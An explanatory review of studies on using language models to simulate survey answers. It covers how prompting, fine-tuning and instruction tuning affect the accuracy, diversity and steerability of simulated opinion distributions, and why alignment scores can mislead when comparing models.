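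Gong and colleagues also found that the errors in the percentages were fairly predictable. A regression based on the question's wording, the group and the prompt explained about half of the variation in error on questions not used to fit it (R² = 0.526). The same approach failed for simulated individuals. A pollster could therefore estimate in advance which of a model's percentages are likely to be more accurate, though Gong and colleagues tested this on a single model and survey.

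Describing may work partly because the model remembers published results. The survey results came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o mini's training data run to October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the data included percentages for their 20 groups, but articles about the survey could have helped. The Pew results behind OpinionQA have been public for even longer. A model that remembers a published table can repeat it without understanding the group in general, but it would lose this advantage on a new survey.

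### Varying the prompt to vary the answers

Some researchers need individual answers rather than percentages. *Survey Response Generation* notes, for example, that simulated individuals can fill in answers missing from a real survey. For such uses, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the prompt at random from one persona to the next, which doesn't increase the number of requests. They used four orders of the options, three wordings of the question and three positions for the persona description, giving 36 combinations.

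On the 100 OpinionQA questions, this lowered GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36. In a test on 13 of the questions, reordering the options alone produced 60% of the improvement, rewording alone produced 56%, and the two together produced 99%. Changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening phrase produced 13%.

Paraphrasing a question also makes the answers more varied when there are no options to reorder. Jang and colleagues asked four open models five free-response questions, such as which city the respondent lives in and what the country's most important problem is. They asked each question 200 times, either with a fixed prompt or with one of ten paraphrases chosen at random. Paraphrasing raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, equivalent to multiplying the number of equally likely answers by about 2.7. Changing only spaces and punctuation raised entropy by 0.01.

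Paraphrasing the prompt increased variety most where a fixed prompt had produced the least. For the question about cities, Qwen3 8B's answers went from the equivalent of 1.5 equally likely cities to about 11. In the two cases where answers were already the most varied, paraphrasing slightly reduced the variety. The experiment measured only how much the answers varied, not whether they became more like real people's answers.

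The method uses the sensitivity to wording and order that makes single answers unreliable. Almost any added spread will improve the score of a model that gives everyone the same answer, so Jang and colleagues checked whether the new variation resembled real disagreement. They compared the gap between Democratic and Republican personas with the gap in Pew's data. The direction was right on 76% of the 25 questions, up from 64%, a difference of only three questions. In a more convincing check, the pooled answers of two open models moved closer to the percentages that the same models stated, and ended nearer those percentages than an even split.

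Jang and colleagues don't report how an even split across the answer options would have scored on their 100 questions. On Meister and colleagues' mix of questions, an even split scored 0.363, almost the same as GPT-4o with varied prompts. The two scores come from different questions, so they aren't directly comparable, but varying the prompt may improve a model only to the level of a guess that uses no information.

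### Right totals, wrong correlations

Even perfect percentages for each question don't show which opinions go together. Suppose a survey asks whether people support a higher fuel tax and whether they support a ban on short flights. The table compares real respondents with a simulated sample that draws each answer independently, using the correct percentages for that question.

| | Support both | Only the fuel tax | Only the flight ban | Neither | Correlation |
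|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Simulated respondents | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

In both samples, 50% support the tax and 50% support the ban, so the simulation would get a perfect score on each question. But anyone who used it to estimate how many people support both measures would get 25% instead of 40%, and would miss that the public is divided into two camps.

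In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They used either a persona prompt or OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model fine-tuned on text by members of different groups, taken from Reddit forums such as "AskAGerman". For each method, they checked the distribution of answers to each question separately from the correlations between questions. They collected 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions for ten groups, including Germans, women, liberals and older people.

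OpinionGPT matched the totals better than persona prompts did for eight of the ten groups. The unprompted model's answers already varied too little, and persona prompts made them vary even less. OpinionGPT made them vary more, often more than the real answers.

Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to every question, then measured how strongly each pair of questions correlated across the ten groups. They compared the pattern of correlations in the model with the pattern in the human data. In this comparison, a value of 1 means the patterns are the same. They repeated the analysis after combining the questions into 12 topics.

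| | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human answers, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The method that was better on totals was worse at reproducing this pattern, and neither came close to the human data. OpinionGPT's correlations between questions were slightly closer in size to the human ones, so persona prompts weren't better on every measure.

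These correlations are calculated from group averages, so they would be correct if every average were correct. But small errors in the averages can make the correlations very wrong. Suppose support for each of two policies is 48% in one group, 50% in a second and 52% in a third. A model that gives the correct figures for one policy but 52%, 50% and 48% for the other is never more than four points off, yet it turns a perfect positive correlation into a perfect negative one. Many survey differences between groups are small, so a model can estimate each group's average closely and still be wrong about which groups are more supportive.

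Ten groups is also a small sample for estimating thousands of correlations. The results provide no evidence about individuals, because no simulated person answered the whole survey, whereas simulated people did in the audit of Lithuanian employees.

### What a score has to beat

A distance of 0.2 or a similarity of 0.8 means little without a comparison. A model should at least beat an even split across the answer options, and several of the prompts and measurement methods above don't. Beating it shows that the model's answers reflect something about how people respond, but not that they reflect the group in the prompt. To show that, they should be closer to the group's real answers than the whole population's answers are, or than the model's answers for a different group are. A fresh sample of real people from the group shows how close any method could be expected to come.

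Judging how well a model predicts individuals' answers requires another comparison, because people tend to answer similarly worded questions similarly. Someone who says they would enjoy using an automated car will probably also say they intend to use one. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) cites earlier work in which similarity of wording explained 60% to 86% of the variance in answers to a leadership questionnaire. A model could use this similarity to predict answers without understanding the topic or the respondent.

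To test this, they built a simple baseline that turns every possible answer into a sentence and represents the sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each missing answer, it picks the option whose embedding is most similar to that of one of the respondent's known answers. They compared two versions of this baseline with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small, all from 2026.

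The task was to predict individuals' missing answers in two surveys when 20%, 50% or 80% of their answers were known. One survey, on automated cars, had 500 respondents and is publicly available. The other, on light electric vehicles, had 426 and has never been published online. The researchers measured agreement with the real answers using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones.

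On the public survey, all three models beat both baselines regardless of the share of answers known, although the better baseline already reached a kappa of 0.41 with half of the answers known. On the unpublished survey, only two models clearly beat the baselines: Gemini with 50% or 80% of the answers known, and GPT-5.6 Luna with 50%. With 20% known, or about four answers per person, no model had a clear advantage, and the better baseline preserved the relationships between questions slightly better than the models did.

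One explanation is that the models' training data included the public survey. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl point out that automated cars have also been studied much more, so the training data may have included many similar surveys. Two surveys are too few to tell these explanations apart. Either way, a high score on a public survey about a popular topic is weak evidence that a model will do well on a new survey, where a prediction would be most useful.

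A forecast that ignores who the respondent is can be just as hard to beat, as the Lithuanian audit showed.

### Training a model on survey results

Researchers can also train a model to predict distributions directly. Each training example contains a group, a question and the percentage of that group who chose each answer in a real survey. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those percentages and the model's probabilities for the answer letters. Like pre-training, this penalises a model for giving too little probability to minority answers.

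Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, trained four models on 3,229 questions from Pew polls. They tested the models on OpinionQA, whose polls were not in the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers of 22 US groups.

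| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The best prompt closed 27% of the gap between an even split and the resampled respondents on both surveys. Fine-tuning closed 57% of it on OpinionQA and 64% on the General Social Survey. The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, with a distance of 0.106 on OpinionQA, did better than the prompted model ten times its size. Asking Llama 3 70B to answer as if it belonged to the group gave a distance of 0.209, worse than an even split.

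The gain on the General Social Survey is good evidence that the models learned more than Pew's style of question. Suh and colleagues report that the models also improved on groups missing from the training data. But these distances don't show how much of the improvement comes from learning how each group answers and how much from learning how Americans in general answer survey questions.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) included a test that helps to separate the two. They trained seven models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries and tested them on new countries, new questions or both. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a random one but still compared the answer with the original country's results. The table shows the average similarity for Llama 3 8B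 Instruct, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Correct country in the prompt | Random country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.613 | 0.599 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.823 | 0.786 |

With the correct country in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the similarity by 0.210. With a random country, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.173 higher than the prompted model with the correct country, so about four-fifths of the gain didn't depend on naming the right country. In the other six models, this share ranged from roughly half to nine-tenths. Most of the gain therefore came from more closely matching how people in general spread their answers over such questions.

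The four Llama and Vicuna models also did better on new countries than on new questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.881 on African countries missing from its training data when it had seen the questions before, but 0.777 on familiar countries with new questions. A new country is a fairly easy test if the model has already seen how 46 others answered the same question. The three Qwen models showed no consistent difference between new countries and new questions.

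Cao and colleagues found that every model they tested, fine-tuned or not, made countries look more alike than they are, and they advise against using language models to simulate survey distributions at present. Suh and colleagues propose a more limited role, in which models help researchers pilot a survey and decide which groups need larger samples, while people still answer the final questionnaire. A rough prediction may be enough to find questions on which nearly everyone will agree. Deciding which groups need larger samples depends on predicting how groups differ, and the test with random countries suggests that fine-tuning improves those predictions much less than the overall score implies.

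## Does instruction tuning make a model harder to steer, and can the loss be undone?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether instruction tuning makes a model harder to steer, mostly because they made different comparisons and counted different things as steering. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) found that models trained with RLHF followed personas more often than models trained with SFT alone. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models on many tasks.

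### Following an instruction and learning from examples

Liu, Diab and Fried compared tuned models only with one another. Even the SFT models had learned to follow instructions, so the results can't show whether tuning made any model more or less steerable than its base version. Their score also didn't measure variety, so fifty copies of one argument for the requested position would have scored 100%.

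RLHF's lead was also uneven. The table shows how often the 70-billion-parameter models supported the requested political position.

| Training | Position only | Persona typical for its group | Persona unusual for its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 85.7% | 86.3% | 75.6% |
| DPO | 89.7% | 90.6% | 81.5% |
| RLHF | 95.1% | 94.1% | 78.5% |

The RLHF model did best when the request was simple or matched a stereotype, but not when the persona went against one. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, however, the RLHF model also did best on those personas, scoring 9 points higher than the DPO model.

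Sorensen and colleagues study "in-context steerability", which they define as a model's ability to use new information in the prompt to override its default predictions. Writing an email in a particular user's style requires this ability, because the model has to infer the style from a few samples. They distinguish it from using examples to call up a skill the model already has, such as translation, where the examples only show which task to do.

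Their main score is the probability the model gives to a person's actual answer. A model that states the typical conservative view with near certainty would do well in the persona study but badly on this score, because many conservatives answer differently. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) uses "steerability" in another sense, to mean changing a model's internal activity directly. In its small test on Olmo 3 7B, DPO reduced this kind of steerability too.

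### The tasks in Spectrum Suite

Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a set of over 90 tasks drawn from more than 40 data sources, to measure in-context steerability. Many tasks concern one person's survey answers, ratings or preferences. Others use random draws from a numerical distribution or collections of interchangeable texts, such as poems in one format.

Every prompt describes a task, then gives examples, each with an output and sometimes an input. In a survey task, the input is a question and the output is the person's answer. After each example, the model predicts the next output, so it can learn more about the person from each answer.

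The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model, two of them in chat style, and kept the best result, so an unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain the tuned models' lower scores.

Accuracy, the share of cases where the model's top answer was correct, was significantly lower after tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly higher in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train these models on. But on eight ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. The tuned models could still learn from examples in general but were worse at adapting to a particular person or distribution.

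### Wrong answers and overconfident answers

Accuracy often dropped only slightly, but the probability of the correct answer could drop very sharply. The table shows both drops for a task in which the model predicts a person's World Values Survey answers after seeing up to 21 of their other answers. The probabilities are geometric means, calculated from the average losses in the paper. The last column shows results after Spectrum Tuning, the researchers' own training method.

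| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, accuracy | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen, accuracy | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama, accuracy | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| Gemma, probability of the real answer | 22% | 1.7% | 26% |
| Qwen, probability of the real answer | 18% | 1.3% | 23% |
| Llama, probability of the real answer | 21% | 17% | 24% |

The tuned Gemma model picked the person's answer nearly as often as the base model did. But when it was wrong, it had usually assigned the right answer almost no probability. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 points for the base model.

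On this survey task, then, tuning mainly removed the model's uncertainty about the person. That matters to someone who wants to simulate a population or know when a prediction is doubtful, but much less to a user who wants a single best guess. Overconfidence can't fully explain the 35 significant falls in accuracy, since a model can be overconfident and still rank the answers correctly.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Tuning may create expectations that examples can't easily override, developers may train too much on tasks with one correct answer, or the models may have become too specialised in particular benchmarks. They did not test these explanations against each other.

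### What Spectrum Tuning restores

Spectrum Tuning is a form of SFT on part of Spectrum Suite. Each of about 39,000 training sequences contains examples of a task in random order. Four-fifths of the sequences begin with a description of the task, and in the rest the model has to infer the task from the first example. The model learns to predict every output but not the descriptions or inputs. Training makes one pass through the data.

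The method works because each output is one draw from a varied set. Before the first example, the model has no information about which person is answering, so its best prediction spreads probability across the answers in the same proportions as the population. As more of the person's answers appear, the best prediction narrows, but only as far as the evidence allows. Ordinary SFT usually shows one good answer per request, so it does little to train the model to match a population or to narrow its predictions this way.

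The researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to the base models and tested the resulting models on tasks from data sources that were not in the training set. On multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models gave the real answers a higher probability than the base models did in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was higher in 3 comparisons, tied in 10 and lower in 2. On free-text tasks, most comparisons were ties. Overall, the tuned models matched the base models' steerability more often than they improved on it.

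A separate test gave models a description and a question, without examples, and compared their answer distributions with known distributions from seven datasets. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning matched the known distributions better than the base models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. The table shows the GlobalOpinionQA results as Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are zero when two distributions are identical.

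| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

The instruction-tuned models did worse than the base models in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task about drawing objects from an urn. These scores come from answer probabilities, and tuned models look worse on this measure than when they are asked to state percentages. The scores therefore show how concentrated the models' answers are, but don't capture all the information the models contain about the population.

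The base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, because without examples they often continued the text in some other way. Spectrum Tuning raised that share to over 90%, nearly as high as in the instruction-tuned models. It also helped with open-ended requests. When the researchers asked for 100 outputs from a description alone, base models produced an average of 5.8 valid and distinct outputs, instruction-tuned models 11.7, and Spectrum-tuned models 36.7.

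In a side experiment that bears on whether the damage is permanent, the researchers also applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already been instruction-tuned. These models' average divergence on the seven datasets fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for models trained from the base version. Their predictions in the multiple-choice tasks were only slightly worse than those of the base-trained models.

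But on general benchmarks, the standard Spectrum-tuned model performed about as well as the base model and mostly worse than the instruction-tuned one. It also often missed exact requirements such as a word limit. Sorensen and colleagues think that giving the best single reply and representing a range of replies may conflict so much that users will need a different model for each.

### Training a model towards one side

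In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, in order to isolate one possible cause of lower steerability. They looked for default collapse, where a model's default answers concentrate on one perspective, and steerability loss, where the model becomes worse at expressing the other perspective on request. A model can have either problem without the other.

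The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two options each. GPT-4 wrote them, and research students checked them. The questions cover six dimensions from the work of Geert Hofstede, who studied how values differ between countries.

| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal voice | Deference to leaders |
| Individualism | Loyalty to the group | Personal choice |
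| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility | Clear structure |
| Achievement | Care and quality of life | Competition and status |
| Time orientation | Past and present commitments | Future benefits |
| Indulgence | Social limits on enjoyment | Freedom to enjoy life |

For example, one question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the schedule open. There is no correct answer, and a user could reasonably want an argument for either option, so a model that can't argue for one of them has lost a useful ability.

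For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, for a total of 12 runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of further one-sided training, not of a base model's first instruction tuning. They tested the models on 1,536 questions left out of training, including all those about work and family.

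The researchers tracked three things during training:

- the default answer, given a neutral prompt
- steerability, tested by describing one pole as a principle and ordering the model to answer by it "without exception"
- recognition, tested by describing a pole and asking which of the two options fits it.

They compared the probabilities of the letters A and B, averaged over both orders of the options. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both poles. A model that gave the same answer under both instructions therefore scored zero on that question, although it had obeyed one of them. They scored recognition the same way.

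### What happened to default answers and steerability

After three passes of SFT, Llama chose the trained side by default on almost every new question. Its steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, and its recognition from 76% to 11%. The results were nearly the same on questions about work and family, which its training data didn't cover, so the model had learned a general preference. All 12 runs showed this pattern.

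Answers in the model's own words changed less. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated them from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement. Default answers were rated for agreement with the trained side, and steered answers for agreement with the requested side.

| Llama 3.1 | Start | After 48 training steps | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice steerability | 88% | 27% | 0.9% |
| Free text, default | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.09 |
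| Free text, told to take the trained side | 6.28 | 6.53 | 6.59 |
| Free text, told to take the other side | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.12 |

When told to take the other side in free text, the final models still leaned toward it on average, but about half as strongly as at the start of training. In multiple choice, the same models almost never chose that side. Training used only multiple-choice questions, so part of this near-total loss is probably a habit of picking a certain kind of option. The rest is harder to explain that way, because the models' written arguments also weakened even though no training example contained free text.

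Another possible explanation is that the trained models had stopped using answer letters, since training taught them to reply with the full text of an option. In three of the 12 runs, the models ended up giving the letters almost no probability. But in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability, steerability was also no higher than 0.9%.

After DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, two models with the same default answers could differ greatly in how well they adopted the other view. Default collapse was nearly complete at every strength of training tested, but steerability stayed above 80% at an inverse temperature of 0.5 and fell below 25% at 20.

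The RLHF results were less consistent. Default collapse rose with the inverse temperature, from 52% at β = 5 to 92% at β = 1,000, which fits the theory's prediction of exponential amplification. Multiple-choice steerability also fell faster at larger β. But in free text the order was roughly reversed, with a final steering score of 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000. Dierking and colleagues conclude that free-text steerability depended on training length, not β. This weakens the general claim that more pressure makes a model less steerable, at least when "pressure" means a weaker pull towards the starting model.

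These runs also included disagreement among simulated annotators. With a 75/25 split, default collapse was 93% at the highest β, about the same as with unanimous annotators. The reward model had learned to favour the majority's choice on nearly every question, so the minority's judgements had little effect on the language model. With a 55/45 split, default collapse was 70%.

### Can't tell or won't say

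A model that fails to take the requested side may be unable to identify which answer fits, or it may be able to identify that answer but still give its usual one. The recognition test separates these cases. It uses the same question, options and principle as the steering test, but the model is asked only which option matches the principle and is told that its own preference is irrelevant. If the model picks the matching option in this test but not in the steering test, the question counts as a "won't" failure. If the model fails both tests, the question counts as a "can't" failure.

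Most failures were of the "can't" type, in which the model could not identify both answers, and recognition fell alongside steerability. Fewer failures came from not following the instruction. At the end of Llama's supervised fine-tuning, recognition was 11% and steerability 0.9%, so on at least a tenth of the questions the model could identify both answers but did not give both when instructed.

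It may be too strong to say that the models can't recognise a side, though. The recognition test is also a choice between A and B, and the models' training had consisted entirely of choosing one side's option, whatever the question. A model trained this way would fail the test even if it still understood both principles. The free-text answers suggest that some understanding remained, because the models could still write arguments for a side that they apparently couldn't recognise.

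To test whether restoring recognition would restore steerability, the researchers further trained the final Llama models only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both poles and no steering prompts.

| Llama 3.1 | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 11% | 94% |
| Steerability | 0.9% | 95% |
| Default answers on the trained side | 100% | 90% |

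Steerability passed 90% after relatively few training steps and ended above its original level, while most of the trained default remained. The steering score for free-text answers also rose above its starting value, to 6.63. However, the model trained towards past and present commitments kept its default on only 35% of questions, and the one trained towards care and quality of life gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time.

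This speed suggests that one-sided training suppressed the ability rather than erased it, since a few hundred questions per dimension would hardly be enough to teach a model what individualism is. But the speed doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues point out that the two kinds of prompt are worded alike, so practice on one may carry over to the other. Recognition training also rewards the model for changing its choice when the stated principle changes, which is most of what the steering test requires.

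### The same experiment with Pew questions

CDEval's questions are artificial and easy to classify, so the researchers repeated the SFT experiment on real survey questions from Pew polls. They replaced the value poles with two pairs of groups: very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, and atheists and Protestants. They reduced each question to two positions and kept it only if more than 65% of one group took one position and more than 65% of the other group took the opposite one. This left 719 political and 97 religious questions, and they used about half of them for testing.

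| | Start | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Politics, recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Religion, steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |
| Religion, recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |

The untrained model already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions. After one-sided training, the model's default answers matched the trained side on 93% of political questions and 89% of religious ones, averaged over the two groups in each pair. Steerability declined only slightly, whereas it collapsed on CDEval. The researchers attribute the smaller decline mainly to the low starting point and to survey opinions being harder to learn and generalise. The religious results are rough because the test set had only 50 questions.

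Recognition rose while steerability fell, which doesn't fit the idea that models become harder to steer because they stop recognising the matching answer. The starting scores also count against this idea. On the political questions, the untrained model followed both instructions 46% of the time but passed the recognition test only 13% of the time, so on at least 33% of the questions it gave the matching answers despite failing the recognition test. It may be easier for a model to answer like a group than to identify which answer matches the group, or the recognition prompt, which was written for value principles, may suit survey questions badly.

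Recognition training also worked here, making the models much more steerable. A model may therefore be hard to steer towards a political group more because it has had little training on such requests than because of one-sided training.

### Adding a target mix of views

Recognition training leaves the default one-sided. For developers who also want varied default answers, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target mix of views for a topic, such as half for each side, and training pays a penalty for departing from it. This adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

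expected reward − (1/β) × (distance from the starting model) − (1/η) × (distance of the model's mix of views from the target)

The new distance is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a smaller η means a heavier penalty for missing the target. The theory treats the penalty as equivalent to a limit on how far the mix may be from the target, with a suitable η for each limit.

Their first theorem says that the target changes how often each view appears but not how the model expresses it. At the optimum,

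new probability of an answer = its RLHF probability × (new share of its view) / (RLHF share of its view)

Suppose that after RLHF a model gives view A in 99% of its answers, with 66% using a better wording and 33% a worse one. If the target lowers view A to 60%, the two wordings fall to 40% and 20%. The better wording is still twice as likely as the worse one, so the model keeps what it learned from the reward about writing a good answer for each side.

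The second theorem gives the new mix of views:

new share of a view ∝ (RLHF share)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α, where α = β/(β + η)

The symbol ∝ means the shares still have to be rescaled to add up to one. If RLHF produces a 99/1 split and the target is 50/50, with β = 10 the favoured view ends at 91% for η = 10, 60% for η = 1 and 51% for η = 0.1.

With the extra penalty and a fixed η, every view in the target keeps some probability, however large β becomes. Without the penalty, a 60% majority of annotators was enough to push an evenly split model above 99.99% for the majority view at β = 50. With the penalty, an even target and η = 1, the majority view's share approaches 60% as β grows, which happens to match the annotators' split. At η = 10, the penalty is lighter and the share approaches 98%, which leaves the minority view with little protection.

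The theorems assume that each answer expresses one view and that training finds the best distribution for each prompt separately. In practice, however, one judge decides which prompts are relevant to the topic, another places each answer on the seven-point scale, and training compares the target with a running total over recent answers to all relevant prompts. A model could therefore match the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. The researchers consider this arguably more natural than varying the answer to a repeated question, but it means that a survey researcher could still get near-unanimous answers to each question.

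Two training runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tested the method. Each run rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target mix for another.

| | Rewarded view, before and after | Distance from the target mix, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for achievement, target for power distance | 43% → 97% | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Reward for indulgence, target for individualism | 82% → 91% | 1.12 → 0.67 |

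Both models moved towards the target, though neither came very close, and the rewarded view still came to dominate its own dimension. In the second run, most of the gain came from neutral answers falling from 24% to 14%, because both targets gave neutrality a share of zero. A developer who wants balanced replies would need a different target, and the mathematics doesn't determine which mix is right.

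The evidence is preliminary in other ways too. The same judge supplied the training signal and scored the final answers, so the models may have learned its scoring biases. The study compared each trained model with its starting point, not with a model trained on the reward alone, so it doesn't show how much of the change the target caused. Dierking and colleagues also leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

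### How far the laboratory results carry over to released models

The one-sided training experiment used extreme conditions and was not meant to describe released models. Each run used 219 to 254 questions from one dimension, almost always with every answer on the same side, and repeated them three times. No example rewarded the model for adapting to an instruction. Commercial post-training includes many such examples, which should protect steerability. Ordinary preference data also put little pressure on a model to favor one side, since Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position.

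Released models don't behave like the final CDEval models either. They usually defend a position named in the prompt, and a persona can override their default answers almost completely. The fall to 0.9% therefore can't be used to estimate how much ordinary instruction tuning reduces steerability. The experiment does support the narrower claim that one-sided training can reduce steerability even when nobody trains the model to resist instructions. Consistent with this, Liu, Xu and colleagues found that their Llama models were harder to move with prompts if early training had given them a clear lean.

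The amount of tuning may matter as well as its content. Dierking and colleagues cite work by Goyal and colleagues on prompts that contradict facts a model has memorised. In that work, models relied more on the information in the prompt early in instruction tuning, and less as tuning continued. If steerability rises and falls in a similar way, the persona study and *Spectrum Tuning* could both be right, although neither study measured models at intermediate stages of tuning.

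The laboratory conditions most resemble those at a company that fine-tunes an existing assistant on its own narrow data. GPT-4.1 mini was a finished commercial model, and its general training did not prevent the loss. At the stronger DPO settings, training on about 1,300 preference pairs, many of them repeats, removed most of its ability to choose the other side's answer. Testing only the default answers would not have revealed this, because they were much the same as at the weakest setting, where the model could still choose either side's answer.

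## What goes wrong when survey answers are used to compare models or training methods?

A survey of default answers can miss a loss of steerability. It can also suggest a false difference, because two models can favour the same answers and still get scores that seem to match them with different groups of people. Besides the models' leanings, the scores depend on how concentrated the answers are, how the researchers asked the questions, how often each model refused, and when the test took place.

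### How concentrated answers can reverse a comparison

Suppose 55% of group A and 80% of group B answer "yes" to a question with only two options. The alignment score is then 1 minus the gap between the model's share of "yes" answers and the group's.

| Model's probability of "yes" | Score with group A | Score with group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 0.56 | 0.81 |

Both groups mostly say "yes", so the table shows no disagreement in which a model could match one group's side against the other's. The evenly split model still seems to represent group A, and the concentrated model group B, because the scores reflect how divided each group is, and group A is almost evenly split while group B is more united.

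Any model that says "yes" less than 67.5% of the time, the halfway point between the groups, will look closer to group A, and changing the temperature can be enough to move a model past that point. A model that says "yes" 60% of the time at temperature 1 scores 0.95 with group A and 0.80 with group B. At temperature 0.5, the same model says "yes" 69% of the time and scores 0.86 with group A and 0.89 with group B, so it appears to represent group B even though its preference hasn't changed.

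These effects don't fully cancel out over a long survey, because in real surveys some groups are more divided than others on most questions.

### Evidence from real surveys

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared each of their 43 models with the residents of the 50 US states. Every model looked most similar to the states whose census answers had the highest entropy. They found the same relationship with Pew's 60 demographic groups and with 60 national populations in international surveys.

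This offers another explanation for some of Santurkar and colleagues' results from 2023. The base models they tested were closest to people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. These groups' answers to Pew's questions are closer to an even split than those of other income, ideological and religious groups. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had singled out as badly represented, have the least even answers of any age group and marital status, respectively. The scores may therefore depend more on how evenly each group's answers are split than on the models.

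Three large tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, didn't fit the pattern on Pew's questions until the researchers corrected for option order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the apparent shift of OpenAI's tuned models towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could also be an artefact, but that is less certain. Near-even answers can't be the cause, because text-davinci-003 usually gave one option more than 99% of the probability. The cause might still be a bias towards certain letters or positions.

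A model that concentrates its answers on one option scores lower for similarity to human answers when people are divided. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as members of various groups and compared its answers with those groups' real ones. The model differed significantly from about 35% of the groups on the questions with the least divided answers, and from nearly all of them on the most divided questions. A comparison between a base model and a tuned one therefore depends partly on how many contentious questions the survey contains, and a researcher could change which model scores higher by choosing different questions.

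Newer studies can check for this problem. Wightman and colleagues scored only each model's most frequent answer, so the scores didn't reflect how much a model's answers varied, even though DeepSeek V4 departed from its most frequent answer in 25% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 5%. To see whether the groups' own answering habits affected the scores, the researchers measured how far each group's answers typically were from the middle of the scale and calculated how well a model that always chose the middle would have scored. Groups' tendency to give extreme answers didn't explain the main findings, though it may account for part of the pattern for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large.

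### One set of answers, several verdicts

The choice of distance measure can matter as much as the choice of model. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) scored the same simulated answers to security surveys in two ways. Models looked close to the human respondents on a score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most looked far from them on one based on the chi-square statistic. They reproduced the general shape of the human answers but gave too much probability to rare options.

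Two measures of similarity can give very different scores for the same answers. Suppose people split 60/39/1 over three options and a model splits 55/35/10. One minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.97, which looks excellent. The chi-square score is only 0.55, because it divides each squared error by the human share, so the 9-point error on the rare option dominates. Both figures are correct, but the chi-square score is more useful if rare answers matter, for instance when estimating how many people hold an extreme view.

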